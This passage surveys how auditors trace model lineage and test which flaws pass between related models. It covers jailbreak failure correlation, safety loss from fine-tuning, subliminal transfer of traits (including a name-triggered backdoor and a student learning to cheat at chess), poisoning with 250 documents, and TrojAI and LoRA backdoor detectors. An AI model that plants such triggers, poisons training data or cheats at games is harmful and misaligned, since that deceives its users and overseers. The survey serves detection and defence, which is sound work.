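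Their own method, Witness Overlap, identifies the parent in a pair of models by using a third member of the family, the witness. It works because different fine-tunes of one base usually change the weights in nearly unrelated directions. For example, Alder could be at (0, 0) on a map, Alder-Law at (1, 0) and the witness, Alder-Clinic, at (0, 1). The directions from Alder to the two fine-tunes are at right angles, so the cosine of the angle between them is 0. The directions from Alder-Law to Alder and Alder-Clinic partly align, because both lead back towards the base, and the cosine is about 0.71. The auditor calculates the cosine from each model in the pair and picks the one with the lower value as the parent.

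Real models have billions of coordinates, but the geometry is the same. If *ρ* is the cosine between the changes that produced the child and the witness, and *λ* is the size of the child's change divided by the size of the witness's, the cosine seen from the parent is *ρ* and the cosine seen from the child is

(*λ* − *ρ*) / √(*λ*² + 1 − 2*λρ*).

The second is larger whenever *ρ* is less than *λ*/2. The rule can fail if the two fine-tunes changed the weights in similar ways, or if the witness changed far more than the child. Both were uncommon in the 16 families that Li and colleagues examined, where the average cosine was 0.023 from the parent and 0.553 from the child. With one witness, the method got the direction right in 95.3% of cases, and averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4%. These scores are based on treating the publishers' own cards as correct.

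It is harder to tell whether two models are parent and child or two children of the same parent. Witness Overlap distinguished these with 82.4% accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of pair, but only after Li and colleagues had set a threshold using other model families. An auditor who gets this wrong may conclude that Alder-Clinic inherited a flaw from Alder-Law when both inherited it from Alder.

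The method still got all 37 directions right when Li and colleagues rounded each weight to eight bits in every model from three families and averaged over all witnesses. They did not report testing four-bit compression, which is coarser and much more common among publicly reachable copies.

### Reading descent from training traces

Ogawa and colleagues try to determine which of two related models is the parent without using their weights. Their method, TRACE-Edge, uses log-likelihoods. The auditor supplies a question and its answer, then records the average log-probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens. Training on an example usually raises this average, and a child model starts out with whatever increase its parent had.

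Suppose someone trains Alder-Law further on tax rulings to make Alder-Tax, and the auditor wants to identify its parent. For each candidate, the auditor calculates how much higher Alder-Tax scores on examples from each training task. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

| Candidate parent | Contracts | Tax rulings | Medicine | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder-Law | 0 | +0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
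| Alder | +0.5 | +0.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Alder-Clinic | +0.5 | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

Only the true parent should differ from its child on exactly one task. To favor this pattern, TRACE-Edge scores every ordered pair of models by taking the largest increase and subtracting the larger of the second-largest increase and the size of the largest fall. It then selects the tree with the highest total score.

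In the 25 trees, most of which had seven models, TRACE-Edge identified the right parent for 74.0% of models when it used the actual training examples. With fresh examples of the same kind, it was right for 55.8%, a little better than the 50.7% for a tree built from output similarity. In trees based on an eight-billion-weight Llama model, it was right for 23% with fresh examples, worse than the 33% from naming the root as every model's parent. Outside auditors seldom have the training examples, so the results with fresh examples are the relevant ones for them.

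The methods need different kinds of access and treat merged models differently:

| Method | What the auditor needs | What it can establish | A merge of two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output test | Outputs of the model, the suspected parents and suitable controls | Whether two models are related | Names one parent at most |
| MoTHer | Weights of every model | A tree with directions | Gives it one parent |
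| Witness Overlap | Weights of three or more models from one known family | Which model of a pair is the parent | Places it below a base that both parents share, without naming the parents |
| TRACE-Edge | Log-likelihoods, the root, every model in the tree and a full list of training tasks | A tree with directions | Outside its scope |

Merging is the more basic obstacle, because a merged model can have two parents and a tree allows each model only one. Li and colleagues make no claim about merges of models from different families. An auditor could confirm that Alder-Duo descends from Alder, but would need the publisher's record to learn that its parents were Alder-Law and Alder-Clinic.

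Heavy retraining mainly affects the output test, which becomes less able to detect descent as a descendant's answers diverge from its parent's. Nikolić and colleagues expect this to be rare, since such retraining would cost nearly as much as building a new model. Witness Overlap also requires weights that correspond one to one, so it would not apply directly to a descendant with layers removed. Neither group tested its method against a publisher who deliberately hides a model's origin.

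### From a few known cases to a whole class

A lineage graph can also help an auditor find models that share a property. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, used one to look for "uncensored" models, which answer harmful requests because they never had safety training or someone removed it. Testing every model on Hugging Face would have taken too long, so they inferred from known cases which models were uncensored.

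Lin and colleagues' graph contains 17,104 models and 1,309 data sets. An arrow runs from each model or data set to whatever someone made from it, by fine-tuning, merging, compression, copying or other means. They took these links from the cards and used a language model to turn each item's description into a list of 4,096 numbers. They labelled 1,218 models as uncensored and 1,218 as safety-trained, along with 171 data sets.

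A graph attention network, a neural network designed for linked data, then learned from the labelled cases how much weight to give each of a model's neighbouring items. It combines the neighbours' numbers into a weighted sum, which a classifier turns into a probability that the model is uncensored. If a card has no safety information but names a toxic data set and an uncensored parent, those two neighbours can determine the result.

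The network flagged 11,598 models. On labelled models held back from training, about 99% of its flags were right, and it found about 99% of the uncensored models. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because Lin and colleagues had assigned the labels largely from the models' descriptions, which the network also read. A simpler method that passes labels along the links was right for 87% of models, so the links contain much of the information but not all of it.

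Lin and colleagues also put 55 harmful questions to each of 84 flagged models and judged all 84 to be uncensored. This result doesn't firmly limit the share of wrong flags, because the 84 were not a random sample. Lin and colleagues had picked 12 models made by each of four methods and added their base models. The count of 11,598 is also not an estimate for Hugging Face as a whole, because most of the 17,104 candidates came from searches for words such as "uncensored", which would miss uncensored models whose publishers didn't describe them that way.

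An auditor looking for a hidden defect could start from a few confirmed cases and use the graph to decide which models to test next. This approach would probably work less well than it did here, because publishers often advertise that a model is uncensored but don't mention defects they are unaware of. The auditor would have to rely mostly on the graph's links, and nearly a third of these are missing or wrong in model cards, even for popular text models.

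### Counting running copies

A repository's records show who downloaded a file, but not who is still running it. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project of SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, counted running copies directly by searching the internet for Ollama, a program that lets people run open-weight models on their own machines. By default only the machine itself can reach Ollama, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet.

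Over 293 days the scans found 175,108 such hosts in 130 countries. Of these, 36% appeared only once, while the 13% that appeared more than 100 times made up nearly 76% of all observations. Home connections often change address, so the total may count some machines more than once.

Although the hosts had many owners, they often used the same model families and compression formats. Llama was the most widespread family, followed by Qwen2 and Gemma2, whether SentinelLABS counted observations, hosts or days of operation. The four-bit compression format Q4_K_M appeared on 48% of hosts, and four-bit formats made up 72% of the compression settings observed, compared with 19% for 16-bit weights.

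The survey's text does not give each family's share of hosts, but it reports that 40,694 hosts, or 23% of the total, had both Llama and Qwen2 models. A flaw common to the whole of either family would therefore have reached at least that many hosts. A flaw in a single base model would reach fewer hosts than one common to the whole family, because a family name covers several base models. Chen and colleagues, for example, count Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B as the roots of separate families.

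A flaw tied to the compression format could affect more hosts. About 84,000 hosts (48%) had Q4_K_M models, whichever base models they ran. A faulty conversion tool could affect at most that many, since it would damage only the files it had written. If Ollama itself misread the format, all 84,000 could be affected, but that would be a deployment fault, not a defect in the models.

| Flaw | Hosts over 293 days | Hosts in the persistent core |
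|---|---|---|
| Common to the whole Llama family | At least 40,694 | At least 5,300 |
| Common to the whole Qwen2 family | At least 40,694 | At least 5,300 |
| Tied to the Q4_K_M format | Up to 84,000 | Up to 11,000 |

The last column applies the same shares to the roughly 23,000 hosts that appeared repeatedly in the scans. These estimates are rough because long-running hosts may run a different mix of models. All the figures exclude copies of Ollama that outsiders cannot reach and all other programs that run the same files.

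Someone who can count the hosts with a flaw may still be unable to warn their owners. SentinelLABS could not determine the network type for 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the classification, and notes that security teams often cannot identify who is responsible for a machine they can see.

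## Experiments on which flaws pass between models

A record of which models were derived from which shows where a flaw could have been inherited, but not which models still have it. To find that out, researchers train models that share some ingredients but not others and compare how they fail.

### Two models with the same training

A jailbreak is a prompt that wraps a harmful request in text meant to get around a model's refusals. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same jailbreaks work on two models with the same training.

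Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of base models built from 25 data recipes, each a body of text with its own sources, filtering and mixing. For every recipe, DataDecide includes three models with a billion weights each, whose pretraining runs differ only in their seed, a number that sets the random starting weights and the order of the data. They gave each of these 75 base models the same safety post-training twice, changing only the order of the examples, which made 150 models.

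Every model then answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each, and a separate model, WildGuard, labelled each answer as a refusal or not. This gave each of the 150 models a list of failure rates, one per prompt. If two models fail on the same prompts, their lists correlate strongly.

With only 20 answers per prompt, even identical models would produce slightly different lists, which lowers the correlation. To correct for this, the researchers calculated each model's failure rates separately from its odd-numbered and even-numbered answers. If these two half-lists correlate at *h*, the reliability of the full list is

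*ρ* = 2*h* / (1 + *h*).

They then divided the correlation between models *a* and *b* by √(*ρₐρ_b*). For example, if *h* is 0.90 for both models, *ρ* is about 0.95, and a measured correlation of 0.77 becomes 0.81.

| What the two models share, besides post-training data | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

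Even models that share only their post-training data correlate at 0.779, because almost all of them refuse the bluntest requests and fail against the strongest jailbreaks. Sharing a data recipe adds only 0.032 to this, and sharing a pretraining run adds another 0.173. The order was the same in all 25 recipes.

Models from the same run also share more of their unusual weaknesses. The prompts included 1,212 that combined one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 jailbreak templates. On these prompts, the advantage of sharing a run rose from 0.210 to 0.525 when Chang and colleagues removed the average effect of each template and each request.

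Whether two models come from the same run matters most to an auditor when ranking attacks. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on another model from the same run in 67% of pairs, but in only 27% of pairs from different runs of the same recipe. A list of successful prompts carries over between runs better than a ranking does. The 10% of prompts that most often broke one model broke models from another run of the same recipe about 93% as often as they broke the first.

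### Repeating a run with the same seed

Models from one pretraining run share both a seed and the weights that the run produced. To separate the effects of the two, Chang and colleagues pretrained one of the base models twice more with its original seed, so each rerun started with the same initial weights as the original and read the data in the same order. The reruns used different hardware and software from the original. Graphics processors also don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding, and training can amplify such tiny differences.

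Among models trained on the same data recipe, those from separate runs with the same seed correlated at 0.844 after post-training. This is only slightly above the 0.814 for runs with different seeds and far below the 0.985 for models from a single run. In a separate comparison, sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no detectable difference. The finished weights are therefore what matters. If someone retrained Alder with its published code, data and seed, the new model would probably have its own pattern of weaknesses, and the auditor would have to test it as a separate base.

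### Why the data still affects how often models fail

The recipe had little effect on which prompts a model failed on, but it explained 49% of the variance in how often models failed overall. The pretraining run explained another 32%, and the post-training seed explained the remaining 19%.

These findings are compatible because a correlation doesn't measure differences in overall level. If one model fails on three prompts 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and another fails on them 40%, 50% and 60% of the time, their failure rates correlate perfectly, although the second model fails far more often. A recipe can raise or lower failure rates without changing which prompts cause failures most often.

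The 49% estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 12% to 70%. A single model is also an unreliable measure of its recipe. When Chang and colleagues compared pairs of recipes using one model from each, they ranked 23.4% of the pairs in the wrong order, judged by the average of each recipe's six models.

The same shares give a value for *r*, the correlation within a family that determines an auditor's effective sample size. Two models from one pretraining run have both the recipe and the run in common, so *r* for overall failure rates is about 0.49 + 0.32 = 0.81. A sample of 300 such models in six families of 50 would carry about as much information as seven independent models. The 0.984 figure is not a value for *r*, because it measures agreement across prompts rather than how failure rates cluster in families.

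Chang and colleagues did not test models with more than a billion weights, and several pretraining runs of a larger model would cost much more. The advantage of sharing a run was slightly larger at 150 million and 300 million weights, and it persisted when they replaced the safety data with other public data. WildGuard often missed refusals, so it put the average failure rate at 53%, while an audit of its labels suggested 28%. These errors are unlikely to explain the main result, because two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers themselves and found a similar difference.

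### Safety loss after fine-tuning

The figure of 0.984 comes from models with the same post-training data, but publishers fine-tune descendants on their own data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless data, yet the models became less safe.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on each of two public sets of everyday questions and answers, Dolly and Alpaca, using versions without safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and data set with five seeds and saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each of five passes through the data. A control experiment on Llama brought the total to 150 checkpoints. A checkpoint's harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe requests that it carried out.

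Fine-tuning raised the score substantially in all four combinations of model and data. After four passes through Dolly, Llama could score 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. Testing one of these fine-tunes would therefore give an auditor only a rough idea of how another would score, even with the same base, data and settings.

In the control experiment, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. Its harmfulness rose much less, and with the Dolly questions it fell after one pass. This suggests that most of the increase comes from the new content or format of the training data rather than from fine-tuning itself. Testing the base model can't reveal this effect, because each publisher chooses the fine-tuning data later.

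The size of the loss is hard to interpret because Fraser and colleagues describe their starting models as instruction-tuned but give the repository names of the base versions. Those would have had less safety training to lose.

### Public descendants of Llama and Qwen

*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compares fine-tunes that other people had published, seven of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B, with the safety-trained model from each family's developer. The table shows the changes in two scores out of 100, one for resisting harmful requests in general and one for resisting requests for help with cyberattacks. A negative number means the fine-tune is less safe.

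| Descendant | Family | General safety | Cyber safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Llama | −14.2 | −29.9 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Llama | −5.7 | +4.3 |
| code-instruct | Llama | −3.1 | −2.1 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Llama | −2.0 | +16.2 |
| Abliterated | Llama | −1.9 | +0.7 |
| APIGen-FC-v0.1 | Llama | −1.1 | −4.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Llama | +6.2 | +11.6 |
| Sushi-Coder | Qwen | −13.5 | −15.8 |
| hh_harmful | Qwen | −2.7 | +2.9 |
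| DynaGuard-1.7B | Qwen | +0.5 | −4.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Qwen | +18.5 | +8.2 |

Models descended from the same base differ in general safety by more than 20 points in the Llama family and by 32 in the Qwen family. Labels are a poor guide to these changes. "Abliterated" usually means that a model's refusals have been edited out, yet one model with that label lost only 1.9 points. Qwen3-1.7B-FC's gain of 18.5 points in general safety is also misleading, because the model lost nearly 30 points on a separate measure of answering harmless requests and so had become more likely to refuse in general.

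For the Llama family, Han and Takahashi report average losses of 4.9 points in general safety and 4.8 in cyber safety. These averages count the raw Llama-3.2-1B as a fine-tune, although it never had the developer's safety post-training. Without it, the average losses are 3.1 and 0.6 points, so almost all the apparent loss of cyber safety comes from that one model.

These averages also don't estimate the loss among public fine-tunes in general, because of how Han and Takahashi chose their models. They began with about 2,700 descendants of four base models, used keywords to cut these to about 1,300, and had a language model score the documentation of the remaining models. They then picked well-documented models by hand for variety, deliberately including some that their makers had made unsafe. The results show that descendants can differ widely, but not how common each outcome is.

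The researchers also looked for a sign of safety loss in the models' internal calculations. In many models, one direction in the numbers passed between layers separates requests that the model refuses from those it answers. Han and Takahashi measured how far fine-tuning had turned this direction, but the amount of turning was only weakly related to the loss of safety. In Sushi-Coder, for example, the direction barely turned, although the model lost 13.5 points. An auditor would therefore still have to run the behavioural tests.

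A shared repair may work on related models even if a shared test doesn't. For each model family, Han and Takahashi extracted a safety direction from the safety-trained model and used it to make one small adapter for all the descendants. The adapter raised the Llama family's general safety score by about 8.5 points on average, again counting the raw model. The test prompts came from the same benchmarks as the prompts used to build the adapter, so the gain could be smaller on other prompts. In the Qwen family, the gains in safety came with sharper losses in helpfulness or general ability.

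### Traits that pass through generated data

A model can also pick up a trait from another model's outputs, even if those outputs appear unrelated to the trait. In the main experiment of *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained more than numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named owls more often than it had before fine-tuning.

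For a trait to transfer, the teacher and student normally had to come from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) reports that the original experiments found no transfer of the owl preference from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Cloud and colleagues used gradients to explain why the shared starting point matters. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and let *L* be a loss that falls as a model's preference for owls increases. One small training step changes the teacher's weights by −*εg*, where *g* is the gradient of *L*. Its output on an unrelated input then changes by about −*εJg*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights.

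The student now takes a step of size *α* to bring its own output closer to the teacher's, which changes its weights by −*αεJᵀJg*. To a first approximation, the effect on the student's own owl loss is *g* multiplied by this change:

−*αε gᵀJᵀJg* = −*αε*‖*Jg*‖².

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's preference for owls either increases or stays the same, even though the input had nothing to do with owls. If the student had started from different weights, its *J* would differ from the teacher's, and so would its outputs, for reasons unrelated to owls. The formula would then no longer contain a square, and the loss could rise or fall.

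The argument covers one small training step, but real training takes thousands. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends it to many steps and argues that part of the alignment survives. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, while the student trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on random noise. Over 100 repetitions, the student still recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

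The student's training gradient pointed slightly towards better digit recognition in 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the gradient's alignment with digit recognition causes the transfer, at least in a small network. Removing the component has limited use as a defence, because calculating it requires knowing which trait to block.

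### How far this transfer extends

Later experiments transferred more serious traits than a love of owls. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student from the same base on the teacher's number sequences. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names, so part of the backdoor had passed through sequences that contained neither names nor French. In another experiment, training on a teacher's numbers led a student to cheat at chess in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model without that training.

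*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models sometimes acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own, so an auditor who tests only for the teacher's trait may miss the transfer.

The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it depends on the rank of the LoRA adapter, which sets how thin the adapter's two matrices are. At rank 32, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training, but at rank 512 it did so in 10.3%. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and they never found it in Llama 3.1.

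How often the trait appeared also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. The rank-32 student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under Qwen's default system prompt, which was used in its training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. An auditor who tests without the prompt used in training could therefore miss the trait.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why only some traits transfer. Telling a model to love an animal shifts its activations in a particular direction, and training a student model on its outputs shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. Adding the direction for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs to a Qwen model without this training did not make it prefer that animal, and students did not acquire those preferences either.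 Blank and colleagues also found that the directions are largely specific to each model, which would explain why transfer between different base models is rare.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a student model can pick up a teacher's preference by training on numbers the teacher generated. They trained many students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and trained control students on numbers from unbiased models. They counted a student as a clear case if it favoured its teacher's favourite animal more than every control did.

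| Teacher and student | Clear cases | Median rise among clear cases, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures, Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can therefore happen without a shared base, but it is usually far weaker. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student's general language ability got worse. Tang and colleagues also achieved transfer while training all the weights of a small Pythia model, so an adapter isn't always necessary, as Nief and colleagues had concluded.

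While preparing these comparisons, Tang and colleagues found that some published Pythia models, released as having different random starting weights, used the same seed for those weights, so they had to retrain them. Any earlier study that relied on that difference would have had the same error.

If someone fine-tunes a copy of Alder on Alder-Law's answers, the new model may acquire a trait that Alder-Law has and Alder lacks. To catch this, the auditor must either know where the training data came from or test the new model directly.

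### Flaws that come from shared documents

A few hundred documents in shared training data can pass a flaw to unrelated base models. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, making them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The same number of documents worked on the largest models even though they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

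An auditor therefore can't assume that a large data set protects a model from a few bad documents. This result is consistent with Chang and colleagues' finding that a shared recipe has little influence on which jailbreaks work. Documents written to teach one specific response can have the same effect in many training runs, while resistance to thousands of different jailbreaks depends on details that vary from run to run.

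### When one test per base is enough

Testing Alder can replace testing its descendants only if the descendants copied the faulty part and later training left it unchanged. Alder's under-trained token meets both conditions, which the auditor can confirm by comparing one row of weights in each model's file. The descendants also copied the part that causes Alder's wrong doses, but later training changed it.

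Testing one safety-trained model for jailbreaks helps the auditor choose which prompts to try on models built from the same weights. It does not show how often those models will fail, because fine-tuning on harmless data can change the failure rate, and even a different random seed affects it.

| Flaw | What one test of the base can cover | What still needs testing |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty part copied unchanged, such as an under-trained token | All descendants that kept the part | Files in which training or compression may have changed it |
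| Wrong facts learned in pretraining | Which questions to ask | Descendants trained on the same subject, and merges |
| Weakness to particular jailbreaks | Which prompts to try first | Every descendant with different post-training, and every new pretraining run |
| Safety lost in fine-tuning | Nothing beyond a baseline for comparison | Every fine-tune |
| Trait acquired from generated data | Nothing beyond a baseline for comparison | Every model trained on another model's outputs |
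| Backdoor from poisoned documents | That base, if the test can find the trigger | Every other base trained on the documents, and descendants to see whether it persists |

Finding a flaw in the base model, Alder, is more informative than finding none, because its descendants are likely enough to share the flaw that the auditor should check them for it. A clean result on Alder gives the auditor no information about flaws that the law firm, the hospital or the hobbyist may have added.

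## Experiments with planted backdoors

To measure how well a backdoor detector works, researchers build their own collections of models, because nobody knows which models in a public repository have a backdoor. They train many models, plant a backdoor in some of them, hide which ones, and score detectors on how well they tell the two groups apart.

### TrojAI's hidden test sets

The largest such effort was TrojAI, a programme run from 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a collection of 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor. NIST and its partners built the collection in rounds, each with its own task. They started with image classifiers and went on to text classifiers, object detectors, navigation agents, malware detectors and finally large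 language models with up to 9 billion weights. Only 194 of the models, or 1%, were large language models.

Most rounds had three sets of models. NIST published the training set with labels so that teams could develop their detectors. It kept the test set on its own computers and ran each team's submitted detector there, without network access, to estimate the probability that each model had a backdoor. This prevented teams from studying the test models by hand and put them in a position like that of a buyer who has to check a finished model with an automatic tool. NIST also kept the third set, the holdout, secret and used it to check whether a team had fitted its detector too closely to the test set.

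TrojAI first scored detectors by cross-entropy. If a detector assigns a probability *p* that a model is backdoored, the penalty is −ln *p* when the model is backdoored and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is clean. For a clean model, a probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 2.3, and 0.999 gives 6.9. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without improving their detectors. The programme then switched to the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

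A detector with a high AUC can still raise too many false alarms for scanning a repository. Suppose 5% of clean models score higher than every backdoored model, and the other 95% score lower than every backdoored model. The AUC is 0.95, but any cut-off that catches a backdoored model also flags at least 5% of the clean ones. If backdoors are rare, these false alarms would far outnumber the correct detections.

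The holdout set matters because teams could submit about every 12 hours and see their scores. On a test set of 120 models, half of them backdoored, the best of 50 random submissions would have an AUC of about 0.62. The first round with large language models had only 12 test models, so the best of 50 would reach about 0.89. The rounds with large language models had no holdout set to reveal such lucky scores.

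False alarms were a major problem throughout the programme. A badly trained classifier that keeps mistaking one kind of object for another can look as if it has a backdoor. A sound model can too, when someone deliberately searches for inputs that fool it, called adversarial examples. NIST's team therefore tried to make all the models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples. Public repositories don't screen models for these qualities, so a detector that did well in TrojAI would probably raise more false alarms there.

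### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Most TrojAI detectors used one of two strategies. One of these, weight analysis, looks for unusual patterns in a model's weights without running the model. One team calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as the mean, the spread and the largest singular values, and trained a classifier on them. Another subtracted a reference model's weights, selected the 1,000 weights that best separated the labelled models, and fitted a logistic regression to them. The table shows the AUC of both methods and of the best competing method the second team listed.

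| Round | Task | Layer statistics | Individual weights | Best listed rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Navigation agents | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Navigation agents | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
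| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

Weight analysis did well in most rounds but poorly in round 13, where selecting individual weights was hardly better than guessing. A rival detector scored 0.93 on the same task, so the models contained usable evidence. The same method had scored 0.96 on object detectors in round 10, so the task alone doesn't explain the failure. Results for malware detectors also varied, from 0.99 in round 17 to 0.72 in round 18.

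The teams trained a new classifier for each round, so these scores don't show that one detector works in many domains. Reese and colleagues conclude that techniques that work for images often fail for language, and that adapting them took the teams a lot of work. An auditor can't assume that a detector validated on image classifiers will work on Alder.

Weight analysis also depends on the weights from which training started. Subtracting one model's weights from another's shows what training changed if both started from the same weights. Models that started from different random weights have no common neuron order, because swapping two neurons along with their connections leaves a network's outputs unchanged. The weight in a given position may therefore serve different functions in two such models. The team that used individual weights therefore sorted each layer's weights by size. This raised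 the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small digit classifiers trained from scratch. On one type of image classifier from round 11, which had started from published weights, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 because sorting discards each weight's position.

Most public models are fine-tunes, which are easier to audit by analyzing their weights, as long as the auditor knows the right base model. With the data and the type of trigger held fixed, detection was less accurate for larger models, probably because a larger model can spread the backdoor's changes over more weights. However, the larger models also had different designs and produced more statistics for the classifier to fit, so the comparison is imperfect.

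Trigger inversion, the other strategy, runs the model and searches for an input that produces the hidden behaviour. For an image classifier, a program can look for a small patch that makes the model assign many kinds of pictures to one class. It repeats this for every class, and if one class needs a much smaller patch than the rest, that patch may be close to a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially on the larger models of later rounds, although it needs much more computation. Text is harder to search than images because a program can't change a word slightly, as it can a pixel, and see whether the result improves.

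A backdoor can be hard to remove even after it is found. TrojAI scored each repair by multiplying two fractions, the fraction of the backdoor's success rate that the repair eliminated and the fraction of the model's ability that it preserved. A repair that cuts the trigger's success rate from 100% to 40% and the model's test score from 60 to 57 would score 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The best entry in a late-2024 round on language models averaged 0.52. When models inherit a backdoor from a shared base, replacing them with models built from a clean base may therefore be safer than repairing each one.

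### Backdoors that nobody planted

TrojAI also found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that work like backdoors although nobody planted them. They can arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut from its data. For example, if nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, a classifier may rely on the grass to recognise cows. Someone who notices the shortcut can use it as a trigger.

Natural trojans make detectors harder to score. In these experiments, the label "sound" means only that the researchers planted no backdoor in the model. If a detector finds a real shortcut in such a model, the finding counts as a false alarm, even though an auditor might want to know about the weakness. In a repository, the auditor often couldn't tell whether someone had planted a strange trigger deliberately.

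Suppose Alder's training data included many hospital letters, and those with one clinic's letterhead all described mild cases. Alder could learn to treat the letterhead as a sign that a patient is well, and Alder-Clinic could inherit the flaw. The auditor would trace and repair it in much the same way as a planted backdoor. Reese and colleagues found that some of the TrojAI methods can help find and fix such accidental flaws too.

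### A detector for LoRA adapters

An adapter is easier to inspect than a full model because it contains only the changes to the base model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that needs neither the trigger nor the training data and never runs the model.

The detector examines four weight matrices in a single layer, the twenty-first. These matrices, called the query, key, value and output projections, control attention, the process by which each token draws information from earlier ones. The adapter adds to each projection an update *BA*, the product of two thin matrices. The singular values of this update, *σ*₁ ≥ *σ*₂ ≥ … ≥ *σᵣ*, measure how strongly it acts along each of its *r* independent directions.

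*BA* can have thousands of rows and columns, but the auditor can get its singular values from a much smaller matrix. A standard method called QR factorisation writes *B* as *Q*₁*R*₁ and the transpose of *A* as *Q*₂*R*₂, where the columns of *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The update is then

*BA* = *Q*₁(*R*₁*R*₂ᵀ)*Q*₂ᵀ.

The matrix in brackets is only *r* × *r*, or 16 × 16 in the main experiment, and has the same non-zero singular values as *BA*. The detector calculates five statistics from each update. Two invented updates, each with four singular values, illustrate these statistics. The first acts equally in all four directions, with singular values of 1, 1, 1 and 1. The second acts mostly in one direction, with singular values of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

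| Statistic | Calculation | Even update | Concentrated update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | *σ*₁ | 1 | 3.7 |
| Overall size (Frobenius norm) | √(Σ*σᵢ*²) | 2 | 3.7 |
| Concentration | *σ*₁ / Σ*σᵢ* | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Entropy | −Σ*πᵢ* ln *πᵢ*, where *πᵢ* = *σᵢ* / Σ*σⱼ* | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| Kurtosis | Prominence of extreme values among the entries of *BA* | Depends on the entries | Depends on the entries |

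The reasoning is that a backdoor often links one trigger to one response, which may need only a single strong direction, while an ordinary task spreads its changes more widely. Five statistics for four projections give 20 numbers. The detector rescales each one by its mean and standard deviation in the training set. It then combines the rescaled numbers *z*₁ to *z*₂₀ in a logistic regression,

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*₂₀*z*₂₀)),

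and flags the adapter if *p* exceeds a cut-off. The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from adapters with known labels.

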